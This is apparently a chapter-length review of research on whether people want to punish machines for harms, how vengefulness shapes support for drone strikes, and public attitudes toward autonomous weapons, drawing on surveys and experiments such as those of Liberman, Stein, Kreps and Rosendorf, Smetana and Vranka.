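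Companies have an obvious interest in blaming their machines. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, cite Air Canada's attempt to distance itself from what its customer service chatbot had told a passenger. The attempt failed, and the ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. Most of the experiments suggest that the public, though perhaps easier to distract than judges, is not very easy to distract. When a story includes a human with a clear duty to prevent the harm, people usually blame that human more than the machine.

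### What nobody has measured

Ungless and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, robotics and law on the public's wish to punish AI, and found very little that measures this wish directly. They are concerned about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to a harm by AI leaves the victims and the public unsatisfied. This gap could exist even when somebody deserves punishment, unlike Danaher's, which exists only when nobody does. For example, a court might convict a plainly reckless developer, and the victim might still feel that the AI that hurt her had gone unpunished.

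Researchers have often measured blame and assumed that punishment goes with it, which is part of the difficulty. Ungless and colleagues give the example of an earlier study of self-driving car accidents, whose blame scale included a question about what each party deserved: punishment for the engineer, financial punishment for the company, and destruction for the car. Someone who wanted to scrap a dangerous car would therefore have scored as blaming it. Dawtry and Callan's first two experiments have the opposite problem, because their blame score included agreement that the robot caused the accident, and a person can agree that a falling branch caused an accident without blaming the branch. Dawtry and Callan dropped the item in their third experiment, and Kneer and Christen avoided the problem by asking about causal and moral responsibility separately.

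It is also not known which punishments people would accept for a machine. Legal writers have suggested deleting an AI as the equivalent of execution, or making it work for the public good as the equivalent of community service. Ungless and colleagues doubt that the public would see these as punishments. Deletion may not look like harm, and people might regard community service as simply using the software. They also ask whether reactions to robots carry over to programs without bodies. A crowd can watch someone crush a robot, but might see little when someone deletes a file.

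These experiments are limited by their reliance on stories. Malle and colleagues paid participants 35 cents for a task that took about three and a half minutes. Nobody in any of the war experiments had lost a child or a comrade, and people answering questions about a fictional airstrike may be calmer, or more careless, than people who have. In a few studies, a machine wronged the participants themselves, though only in small ways. In one, people hunted for objects with a humanoid robot called Robovie and would win $20 if they found at least seven. All of them did, but Robovie told them they had found only five. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most of them argued with it, some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame.

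Ungless and colleagues describe another experiment, by Ferdig and Mishra, in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a sum of money. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they recognised afterwards that money meant nothing to it. This looks more like retribution than anything in the questionnaires, because the loss they paid to inflict could not teach the computer anything or compensate them. Surveys may therefore understate the desire to punish machines, since people answer them after some thought but may act on impulse when they have been cheated themselves. A grieving family has time both to act on impulse and to reflect, and no experiment has followed people for the months or years that a real case takes.

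The experiments also show little about who wants retribution, because Lima and colleagues, Kneer and Christen, and Dawtry and Callan did not measure how strongly each participant believed that wrongdoers in general should suffer. If the most retributive people were also the quickest to blame a general for what his robot did, or the least satisfied when a court deleted it, that would link the reaction to a desire for retribution. Without that measure, the same answers could come from people who want to know what went wrong and make sure that someone fixes it.

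## Vengefulness and support for drone strikes

Political scientists who study public opinion on war measure how strongly people believe in retribution. They find that people who most want wrongdoers to suffer are also more supportive than others of military force, including drone strikes. If belief in retribution made people reluctant to kill by remote control, one would expect the opposite.

### Retributive voters and war

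The political scientist Peter Liberman first approached the subject by using support for the death penalty as a proxy for retributiveness. *An Eye for an Eye* (Liberman 2006) finds that American supporters of the death penalty were significantly more hawkish than opponents about the wars against Iraq in both 1991 and 2003, even after accounting for political ideology and views on the practical case for war. *Punitive Warfare* (Thomas 2012), a master's thesis testing Liberman's theory, reports that death-penalty supporters were 36% more likely than opponents to back the 2003 invasion.

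Thomas also gives a reason to distrust support for the death penalty as a proxy for vengefulness. In a 1983 study by Ellsworth and Ross, only 45% of death-penalty supporters agreed with a description of executions as society's revenge on criminals, while more than 85% thought society gained more from executing murderers than from imprisoning them for life. Some supporters may have been reluctant to admit to wanting revenge, as Thomas suspects. Others presumably thought that executions prevent murders, and people who believe that harsh measures work could favour war for reasons unrelated to what anyone deserves.

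In *Retributive Support for International Punishment and Torture*, Liberman (2013) therefore asked undergraduates directly whether they accepted the principle of retributive punishment. Those who did were more willing to punish a state that sponsored terror attacks on a rival, a state that was spreading nuclear weapons, and a small, unnamed aggressor. They were also more likely to support torturing detainees. These links held when Liberman controlled for party, ideology, humanitarian values, concern for security and beliefs about whether force works. Retributive students were also much more likely to support the death penalty, so death penalty support, the proxy in the earlier study, had some value as a rough measure of retributiveness.

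Still, these are correlations, and people who like the idea of hurting wrongdoers may simply favor force in general. Another of Liberman's studies, which the political science website Good Authority described in 2014, addresses part of this problem. Participants said how strongly they agreed that "those who hurt others deserve to be hurt in return." One group then considered several provocations, such as a North Korean submarine attacking a US Navy warship, and said whether they would support a military response. A second group did the same, but also learned that the attacks had killed people. Retributiveness made no difference to support for force in the first group, but in the second, more retributive people supported it more.

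A general taste for force should have shown up in both groups, since a submarine attack is a good pretext for war whether or not anyone dies. Retribution depends on how bad the wrong was, and killing sailors is worse than damaging a ship. The result fits Carlsmith and colleagues' finding that people base punishments on the seriousness of the crime. It isn't conclusive, because retributive people may also have seen the deaths as a sign of greater danger and supported force partly in self-defence.

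People can also seek revenge against someone who did not wrong them. Liberman and Skitka (2018), in *Vicarious Retribution in U.S. Public Support for War against Iraq*, found that the desire to avenge the attacks of 11 September 2001 increased support for a war against Iraq, which had not carried them out. The effect was strongest among Americans who saw Arabs and Muslims as all alike. Danaher worried that people would punish scapegoats when a robot left them with no culprit, but in this case many people wanted to punish Iraq as well as the actual culprit, al-Qaeda.

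### Stein's drone experiment

The political scientist Rachel Stein extended this research to drones. According to Good Authority, participants in her experiment read about a planned drone attack on a terrorist leader responsible for a deadly assault on a US military base. Some read that he lived in a remote place, so no innocent civilians would die, while others read that he lived in a densely populated area and that the strike would very likely kill innocent civilians.

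Stein measured vengefulness, her term for retributiveness, by how strongly people agreed that justice requires violence to be "repaid with violence." The more strongly they agreed, the more they supported the strike. The prospect of civilian deaths reduced support by about 42 points among people at the lower end of the scale. Among those who agreed somewhat or strongly, it reduced support by only 11 points, which could be due to chance.

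So vengeful people were more favourable to the strike to begin with, and were also much less put off by likely civilian deaths. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of likely civilian deaths depends on how vengeful a person is. Publicity about dead civilians is therefore least likely to move the people whom a campaign against drones most needs to persuade.

Good Authority gives no sample size or margins of error, and Stein does not seem to have published the experiment separately. In a simple comparison of percentages, an 11-point fall would be statistically significant if about 160 people had read each version, so the vengeful group was probably smaller than that. With so few people, a measured fall of 11 points could reflect no real fall or one of more than 20 points, so we cannot conclude that vengeful people did not mind the civilian deaths. The 31-point difference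 between the two groups is more reliable. Even with only 50 people in each of the four combinations of vengefulness and version, chance would seldom produce a difference that large.

Stein argues that the righteousness of punishing evildoers gives people "a psychological buffer" against the guilt of supporting a policy that kills the innocent. If so, vengeful people want something other than retribution as philosophers understand it, since retributivism forbids punishing people who have done nothing. Alternatively, people who believe in repaying violence may care less about foreign civilians to begin with. An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing the terrorist leader with a target that can't deserve punishment, such as an unoccupied weapons store in a crowded district. The buffer should then disappear, but indifference to civilians would remain.

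Stein also told some participants that the foreign government had given permission for the mission, and some that the terrorist was American-born. Neither detail affected support at any level of vengefulness.

### Vengeful, or only hawkish?

In a 2012 survey of about 440 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Thomas tried to separate the wish to punish from hawkishness. He measured punitiveness with four questions about crime and the death penalty, and militarism with three others, which included statements such as "It is necessary to strike at the heart of America's enemies." Participants then rated their support for using American force in six situations from 1 to 5.

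The table shows the change in support for each extra point of punitiveness, before and after accounting for militarism. Asterisks mark results unlikely to be due to chance.

| Use of American force | Ignoring militarism | Controlling for militarism |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a government's genocide | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Help a democracy overthrow a dictatorship | 0.15* | 0.05 |
| Attack terrorists and their bases | 0.20* | 0.01 |
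| Help an ally expand its territory | 0.20* | 0.14* |
| Protect the US oil supply | 0.29* | 0.12* |
| Help a friendly dictator suppress a democratic movement | 0.19* | 0.07 |

Attacking terrorists is the closest of the six to Stein's scenario, but its link with punitiveness disappeared once Thomas controlled for militarism. Punitiveness was still linked to support for helping an ally take land and guarding an oil supply, though neither punishes anyone. Punitive people were no keener than others to stop a government from committing genocide, though such a government could hardly deserve punishment more. This pattern looks more like a general willingness to use force for American interests than a desire for retribution.

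The thesis is an imperfect test of Liberman's theory, though. One of the four punitiveness questions asked whether long sentences and harsh measures are the best way to reduce crime, which is a belief about results. Controlling for militarism may also have removed part of the effect Thomas was looking for. If wanting wrongdoers to suffer makes some people want to strike at America's enemies, then militarism is one of the ways retributiveness leads to support for war. Thomas surveyed people only once, so he could not show which attitude came first. And if retributiveness were just hawkishness, it is hard to see why it was predictive in Liberman's experiment only when somebody had died.

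Thomas's second scenario gave clearer evidence that punishment plays a separate role. In it, the US has helped drive an aggressor out of a neighbouring country, and the aggressor is now weak enough to conquer. Punitive people were more in favour of going on to invade the aggressor, even after Thomas controlled for militarism.

Thomas also told half the participants that civilians would die. Across the whole sample, this lowered support, and punitive people did not react reliably differently from anyone else. He then looked only at the 203 people whose version of the story included no international support for the invasion. In that group, civilian deaths lowered support by about a point among the least punitive and raised it by about a point among the most punitive. If this is true, it goes further than anything Stein found, because it means that some people support a war more when it kills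 civilians. But Thomas had not expected this result, and he found it by searching part of the sample after the main test showed no reliable difference. Searches like that often produce chance results.

Ideology is another possible explanation for Stein's result. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes six studies with thousands of participants in Israel and the United States. Most used a scenario in which a country that has been attacked prepares to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area. The number of civilian deaths participants would accept depended partly on their politics. If vengeful Americans also tend to have the political views associated with accepting more deaths, ideology rather than revenge may explain part of the difference between 42 and 11 points. Good Authority does not mention any control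 for ideology in Stein's drone experiment.

### Leaders and vengeful voters

In *Vengeful Citizens, Violent States* (2019), Stein argues that a leader with a highly vengeful population can use carefully chosen rhetoric to activate people's desire for revenge and turn it into support for war. Voters who might otherwise punish a leader for an unnecessary war then give him more freedom to fight one. On this theory, public demand for retribution weakens the restraint that democracy is supposed to place on leaders.

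Thomas reports that Stein, in a 2011 paper comparing countries, linked the death penalty in democracies to a greater readiness to use military force. Few democracies still have the death penalty, and they differ from the rest in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The evidence on rhetoric is mixed. In Thomas's invasion scenario, half the participants read that the purpose was to punish the aggressor and half that it was to prevent another attack. Describing the invasion as punishment lowered support overall and had little effect on the most punitive people. This is only modest evidence against Stein's theory, because a line of text about an imaginary country is a poor substitute for a president speaking after a massacre. Liberman and Skitka point out that Americans became much more belligerent towards Iraq immediately after 11 September, before President George W. Bush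 began to allege that Iraq was pursuing weapons of mass destruction and had ties to al-Qaeda. Bush could therefore draw on a desire for revenge that already existed.

A leader in that position might well use a drone. A drone strike answers an attack quickly and visibly without risking the country's pilots, and Stein's experiment suggests that the most vengeful voters will be the most willing to forgive a strike that kills the wrong people.

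### What people like about drones

Most Americans who support drone strikes may not want revenge. Polls between 2011 and 2014 showed consistently high support, but Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing for Good Authority, thought the wording of the questions explained some of it. NBC and the Wall Street Journal, for example, asked about using drones to kill "suspected members of Al Qaeda and other terrorists." Such questions presuppose that the strikes hit terrorists, and they don't mention the people living nearby.

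Kreps ran an experiment to test how doubts about drone strikes affected support for them. Support was about 52% with the plain wording, but fell to between 27% and 29% when the question said that the targets might not be combatants or that civilians might die. Doubts about whether domestic or international law authorised the strikes made no reliable difference. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* cites a 2015 Pew Research Center survey in which 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists and 80% were at least somewhat concerned about the danger to civilians, so many people must have held both views.

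Kreps measured a fall in support of 23 to 25 points, which lies between the 11-point and 42-point falls that Stein measured. The two experiments used different questions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but an average fall of about 25 points could easily include one group that reacts strongly against civilian deaths and another that hardly reacts.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, emphasise two features that might make drones popular. A drone's pilot can watch a target for hours and choose when to strike, which should spare bystanders, and may be thousands of miles away and in no danger. With older weapons, commanders usually had to trade one advantage for the other, since a pilot who flew lower to aim better was easier to shoot down. If drones reduce the risk to both bystanders and pilots, the public may tolerate more and longer wars. Walsh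 and Schulzke tested this in a series of survey experiments with Americans. Support was higher for drone strikes than for sending paratroopers, which they attribute to people's reluctance to lose soldiers.

Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argues that people expect more of accurate weapons and so are less tolerant when attacks with them kill civilians. Two experiments gave results consistent with this. Most people therefore seem to hold drones to a higher standard than less accurate weapons. The vengeful participants in Stein's experiment did not, or at least applied that standard much less strictly.

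Europeans are less enthusiastic. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) adapted the paratrooper experiment in a 2022 survey of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Participants read that al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and had recently tried to bomb one of their country's airliners and to send bombs through the post. In the scenario, their government planned to attack the bases with either paratroopers or missiles from drones.

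On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. This difference was reliable but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the German sample alone showed no reliable difference. Telling people that drones would put none of the country's own personnel at risk raised support only to 4.06, even though they concluded that fewer soldiers would die. Reminding people that drone strikes have often killed civilians lowered support by a larger amount. Alparone and colleagues describe a fall of more than one point, although their effect size of 0.27 standard deviations implies a fall of about 0.6 points.

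The story gives participants little reason to want revenge, because the attacks al-Qaeda "attempted" failed and nobody died. Liberman's experiment suggests that retributive people respond to this kind of provocation no differently from anyone else. Walsh and Schulzke had used the same text, so the best-known comparison between drones and soldiers relies on a scenario in which a desire for retribution is unlikely to affect the answer. Alparone and colleagues also did not ask participants about retribution.

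A desire for retribution could also lead people to prefer soldiers to drones, if they think an avenger should face the enemy and share the danger. Some critics of drones similarly argue that killing without risk takes no courage and is therefore dishonourable. Paul Lushenko's *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) used a survey experiment, conducted in March 2021, to test what the public thinks makes a strike legitimate. He varied whether a country used drones tactically, for instance to support troops in a recognised war zone, or strategically, to kill terrorist leaders elsewhere. He also varied whether the country alone set limits to protect civilians or accepted limits from other countries.

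Lushenko found that people combined concern for civilians, soldiers' safety and soldiers' courage in different ways depending on the strikes' purpose and limits, so no single moral norm explained their judgments. Outside control made strikes seem more legitimate, and people could even absolve a country of blame for civilian deaths if it used drones tactically and under multilateral limits. He concludes that critics who object to the lack of physical courage rely on anecdote or their own intuitions. Courage plays some part in people's judgments, so the idea of an honourable avenger still has some influence, but it does not seem strong enough to decide whether most people accept drones. Surveys like this depend heavily on how well the questions capture an idea as vague as legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (Chapa, 2025), a review of a later book by Lushenko and Shyam Raman, raises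 this problem about the book's survey design.

### Does it matter who takes revenge?

Everyone in Stein's experiment read about a drone, and nobody read about commandos attacking the same house, so the experiment cannot show whether vengeful people like drones in particular or would have supported any attack on the man. Liberman's work on torture suggests they would have supported any attack. Retributive people are more supportive than others of both torture, where the punisher is in the same room as the victim, and drone strikes, where the two can be on different continents. Thomas's survey also supports this interpretation. Half his participants considered air strikes in the six situations and the other half considered ground troops, and he found no sign that punitive people cared more than others about the difference. With about 220 people in each half, he could have missed a modest preference.

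No published experiment seems to have compared revenge by a person with revenge by a machine, but the difference might matter. *Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (2026) describes a common distinction in psychology between revenge, which comes from the victim or someone close to the victim, and other punishment, which comes from an outsider such as a judge or juror. On that definition, whether an act is revenge depends partly on who carries it out. A soldier from the attacked country can qualify. A machine might count as the country's instrument, like a rifle, or people might feel that the country had handed its revenge to something with no stake in the matter.

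Intention also matters, at least to the victims' side. After US forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, Americans said they were more satisfied with his deliberate killing than they would have been with an accidental death, such as a plane crash. Firing a missile from a remotely operated drone is as deliberate as firing a gun, since a person chooses to do it. If an autonomous weapon had targeted bin Laden without a human decision to select him, some Americans might have credited the president who sent it, while others might have felt that nobody had really killed him.

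In today's drone strikes, a human operator still decides whether to strike. Stein's vengeful participants could therefore support the strikes without giving up a human punisher, whether or not they thought about the operator. Support for these strikes is good evidence that people will accept revenge from a great distance, but weak evidence about whether they would accept revenge by autonomous weapons.

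A researcher could combine the two kinds of experiment to test whether retributive people want a human to make the decision to strike. Participants would answer Liberman's question about deserving to be hurt, read about an attack that had killed people, and then say whether they supported a response by a soldier, a drone operator or an autonomous weapon. All three would have to be described as equally accurate and equally safe for the country's own forces. If the most retributive participants supported all three equally, they would be treating the autonomous weapon as just another means of retaliation. If they supported the autonomous weapon less than the other two, and other participants did not, that would be the first direct sign that retributive people want a human to make the decision.

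## Public support for autonomous weapons

Researchers have gathered considerable evidence on why the public dislikes autonomous weapons. In one experiment, they assured participants that there would be someone to blame and tested whether this changed support for the weapons.

Polling suggests that the lack of anyone to blame is an important reason people oppose autonomous weapons. In a 2018 Ipsos poll of 18,795 people in 26 countries, 61% opposed the use of these weapons in war and 22% supported it (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Amnesty International (2019), which campaigns for a ban, reports that 66% of the opponents thought the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", while 54% of the opponents, or about a third of everyone polled, were concerned that the weapons would be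 "unaccountable".

In experiments that vary the facts, fear of error matters more to opponents of autonomous weapons than lack of accountability. It seemed to matter less when a poll asked opponents for their reasons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) cites a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 53% of opponents said that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% worried about technical malfunctions. But opponents could give several reasons, and, as with punishment, people tend to agree with any respectable reason on a list.

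### The dispute over the "public conscience"

Public opinion about new weapons may have some legal weight because of the Martens clause, which appears in the Hague Convention of 1899 and the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Where the treaties have no specific rule, the clause refers states to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what that requires. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons violate the clause, and campaigners later made the same argument at treaty talks in Geneva.

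In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans to test whether the public was as hostile to autonomous weapons as Human Rights Watch supposed. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% opposed the weapons, with nearly 40% of the sample strongly opposed, and 53% supported the new campaign to ban them. Opposition was highest among the well educated, the well informed and the military.

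Carpenter also had people explain their answers in their own words, and sorted the explanations by theme. She reported in Good Authority that three of the four most common themes among opponents were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Some opponents feared hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant, and a very few mentioned a robot uprising. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and hardly any of them thought the weapons might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do.

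Opponents were also concerned about moral accountability. Carpenter illustrates this with a respondent who thought that if nobody is watching the destruction, "you are basically washing your hands of the pain that you are causing". The objection is that people who use force should face what they are doing, not that someone should be punished for a mistake. This makes it closer to the demand for a human punisher than to the demand for a culprit, but the respondent did not suggest that the targets deserved to die.

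Three years later the political scientist Michael Horowitz published an experiment based on Carpenter's question. When he gave people no scenario, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and the rest were unsure. Support rose when he told other participants that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens clause.

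Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She thought that Horowitz had led people to the answers he got, and that his scenarios were one-sided, since none described a weapon that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She also thought he was measuring the wrong thing, because the Martens clause is about people's consciences and he had measured when people will set them aside. Similarly, people become somewhat more willing to accept torture if a survey describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture will work, but this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to it.

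Carpenter added that 50% of Horowitz's participants remained strongly opposed even after he described the weapons as necessary and effective. This figure is hard to reconcile with a rise in support, because only 48% had opposed the weapons when given no scenario.

Horowitz replied that he had not claimed to measure the public conscience. He pointed out that some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had not described them as worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He also criticised her method, arguing that a plain question cannot separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons, since a pacifist will oppose autonomous weapons along with all others. Many people also have no settled opinion, and those with moral objections may find them hard to put into words.

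Carpenter and Horowitz were largely answering different questions. Carpenter has the better argument about the clause, because a public that accepts a weapon to save its own soldiers may still think the weapon is wrong. But a government that wants such a weapon will certainly tell voters that it protects troops, so Horowitz is more persuasive about politics. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agree that the clause gives the public a say, but criticise the design of many of the polls.

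Horowitz's point about unspoken motives is especially relevant to retribution, because people may want there to be a person to punish without saying so in a comment box, or even knowing it. A better test is to tell only some people that an officer will have to answer for any unlawful deaths, and see whether they are more willing than the others to use the weapon.

### Promising people a culprit

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka included this test in an experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read that their country had joined a United Nations mission against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The mission had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could attack with one of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program would for the other. Both drones would keep the mission's troops out of danger, and both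 might hit civilians by mistake. Participants said which drone the commander should use.

The researchers divided participants into five groups and gave them different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. One group also read that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise this risk and would be held accountable if the strike killed civilians unlawfully.

The table shows the results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the number of people who chose it divided by the number who did not, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds doubled. The percentages marked "about" are calculated from the odds ratios.

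| What participants read | Odds ratio | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about relative risk | | 7% |
| Both drones are equally risky | 2.0 (compared with no information) | about 13% |
| Equally risky, and officers will be held accountable | 1.2 (compared with equal risk) | about 16% |
| The piloted drone is modestly riskier | 10.2 (compared with equal risk) | about 60% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | 1.2 (compared with modestly riskier) | about 65% |

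Promising that officers would be accountable made no reliable difference. Each group had about 190 to 200 people, so the experiment could have missed a real increase of nine or ten percentage points, but not one close to the 47-point difference between equal risk and a modest advantage for the autonomous drone. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka repeated the comparison in a separate survey of 1,037 people and again found no effect.

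This does not prove that people are indifferent to blame, because the promise may not have convinced them. In the larger survey, most people thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable (57%) or morally responsible (55%) for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous. People who had read about the accountable officers were no less likely to think so. The promise also applied to the piloted drone, because it covered the whole strike. The experiment therefore shows that a government can't win much support for autonomous weapons just by announcing that officers will answer for them, but not what would happen if people believed the announcement.

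Respondents' beliefs about responsibility are better evidence against the importance of blame. If the lack of a culprit put people off autonomous weapons, those who thought one would be harder to find should have been more likely to choose the piloted drone, but they were not. The odds ratios were 0.99 for legal accountability and 0.98 for moral responsibility, where 1 means no relationship. Few people seemed to think of the issue unprompted. Only eight of the 216 people in the group with no risk information mentioned responsibility when invited to explain their choice.

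Most of these Americans therefore noticed a possible retribution gap once a questionnaire raised the subject, but it did not affect their choice. Perhaps they thought it would be harder to hold a person accountable but not impossible, and expected to find a culprit anyway, as Kneer and Christen's participants did.

The choice also came before anyone had died, so the result does not contradict Danaher's prediction that people will be angry afterwards. The demand for a culprit might do nothing to stop an army from deploying autonomous weapons, but still cause the army serious trouble after a massacre.

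### Fear of error

Most people prefer the piloted drone partly because they expect it to make fewer mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had another 300 Americans read the version with no risk information and estimate the chance that each drone would misidentify its target. They estimated, on average, about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who thought the autonomous drone was less likely to make a mistake were more likely to choose it. In the main experiment, participants who explained why they preferred the piloted drone often wrote that a person would be better at telling civilians from insurgents.

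This helps explain why just saying that the drones were equally risky seemed to double the odds of choosing the autonomous one. That result is fragile, because it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the US population, and also when they left out people who could not remember the risk figures. The much larger effect of making the autonomous drone safer remained in the checks.

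Error cannot fully explain the preference, though. About 87% of those who read that the drones were equally risky still wanted the pilot. This figure doesn't show that they felt strongly, because the researchers made participants choose a drone even if they first answered "neither". If two drones are equally accurate, a mild preference for human control is enough to determine the choice. For many participants the preference probably was mild, since a modest difference in risk outweighed it.

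About a third of participants still chose the piloted drone when they read that it was much more likely to kill civilians. Some may not have believed the figures. Others may firmly object to letting a machine decide whom to kill, and this group should include anyone who insists on a human punisher. The researchers did not measure retributiveness, so the number of participants who insisted on a human punisher is unknown.

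### Dignity and "human hands"

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or decide to show mercy. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did not vary dignity in their experiment because they assumed that autonomous weapons always violate it. Instead, they reached 836 of the participants a month later and measured how much each one cared about dignity.

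The measure averaged three ratings. Participants said how much they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about a prison system that planned to use an autonomous machine for executions and said whether this would be a more serious violation of the prisoners' dignity.

People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. However, the link was not reliable among those who had read that the autonomous drone was safer, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and being killed by a piloted one, but 41% thought it was less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

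The three ratings should not be combined if the question is about retribution. Someone who wants terrorists to suffer may well disagree that they should be treated with dignity but strongly agree that only humans should kill humans, because he wants a person to do it. Combining these answers would give him a middling score. The statement about who may kill is the study's closest measure of demand for a human punisher, and it would be useful to know how it alone relates to people's choices.

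In written comments, a few participants also preferred that a human do the killing. One thought that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others wanted a human because humans have compassion or can make a moral choice not to fire. These participants may share a preference for opposite reasons. Some want a pilot who might spare the target, while a retributivist wants a pilot so that the target gets what he deserves from someone who understands it. The comment about human hands could reflect either reason.

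### Convictions that depend on results

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that people's moral objections to autonomous weapons depend partly on what the weapons can do. They argue that how stable people's attitudes are depends on whether they hold them as moral convictions, and on whether they care about what the weapon inherently is or about the results of using it. They tested this in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

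The combinations give four kinds of reasoning. *Morally Opposed?*, an earlier draft by Horowitz and Maxey (2020), calls them operational outcome, moral outcome, moral instinct and technology scepticism. Suppose four people oppose an autonomous drone. The first thinks it will miss, the second is morally outraged because it will kill children, the third believes no machine should ever take a life, and the fourth just doesn't trust computers. An accurate drone should satisfy the first two, even though the second has a strong moral conviction, but it would give the third no reason to change her mind.

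Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had a mix of reasons, and that some people's attitudes depended on results, above all on whether the weapons would protect civilians. These findings fit the drone experiment, in which many people switched to the autonomous drone once it was the safer choice for civilians. They also make the dispute with Carpenter less stark, because a person who changes her mind when she learns that a weapon will spare civilians may still be following her conscience.

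Under this scheme, the public's wish for a human punisher would probably be more stable than its wish for a culprit. Better laws or sensors would not satisfy the wish for a human punisher, because the weapon would still be a machine.

### Whom the weapon kills

If people thought of an autonomous strike as punishment, it should matter to them who the target was. A terrorist who has murdered civilians deserves punishment as a conscript in a foreign army usually does not. Some researchers had also suspected that scenarios about terrorists exaggerated support for autonomous weapons.

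Rosendorf, Smetana, Dahlmann and colleagues tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in *Mind over Metal*. They described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and varied the information about targeting errors. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

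The result suggests that the effect of error is not limited to Americans. It is also evidence against two simple ideas about retribution. One is that people want a human to punish those who deserve it, which should have made them more reluctant to use an autonomous weapon against terrorists than against soldiers. The other is that they want the guilty dead and don't care how, which should have made them less reluctant. The two tendencies could have cancelled out. An aggressive state has also done something wrong, so the difference in what the enemies deserved may have been too small to matter, whereas Stein's drone experiment had a clearer culprit.

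In another study, Paul Lushenko, who had earlier studied the legitimacy of drone strikes, and several co-authors surveyed representative samples of Americans and Israelis. They varied whether an operator or a machine had the authority to decide on a drone strike, and whether participants learned about the target through words or pictures (Lushenko 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). No results seem to have been published so far.

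Lushenko wants to know whether drones gain support by making their targets seem less than human. He distinguishes between language that likens people to animals, which arouses anger and disgust, and images that reduce them to objects on a screen, which produce indifference. He expects the images to have the stronger effect. If support for machine decisions came mainly from indifference, a desire for revenge would be a poor explanation for it, because people have to see a target as a person to think he deserves punishment. Anger would be easier to connect with revenge, especially in Israel, where the researchers hope to learn how the war in Gaza affects people's answers.

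### Six military uses of AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six uses of military AI, because most military AI does not choose whom to kill. Respondents rated the uses on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Ipsos ran the survey in early 2026. The table gives average scores in four of the countries.

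| Use of AI | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggest ways to attack during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
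| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but only the British gave it an average score below the midpoint of 4. Average support across all six uses was lowest in Britain (4.61) and highest in China (5.39). People objected much less to a machine acting on its own when it was jamming radios, so the combination of autonomy and killing seems to bother them.

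Respondents disagreed much more than the averages suggest. The standard deviation of the American scores for the autonomous system was 1.97, almost exactly what it would be if equal numbers had chosen each of the seven points. In addition, 22% of Americans and 33% of French respondents gave no rating, which supports Horowitz's view that many people have no settled opinion.

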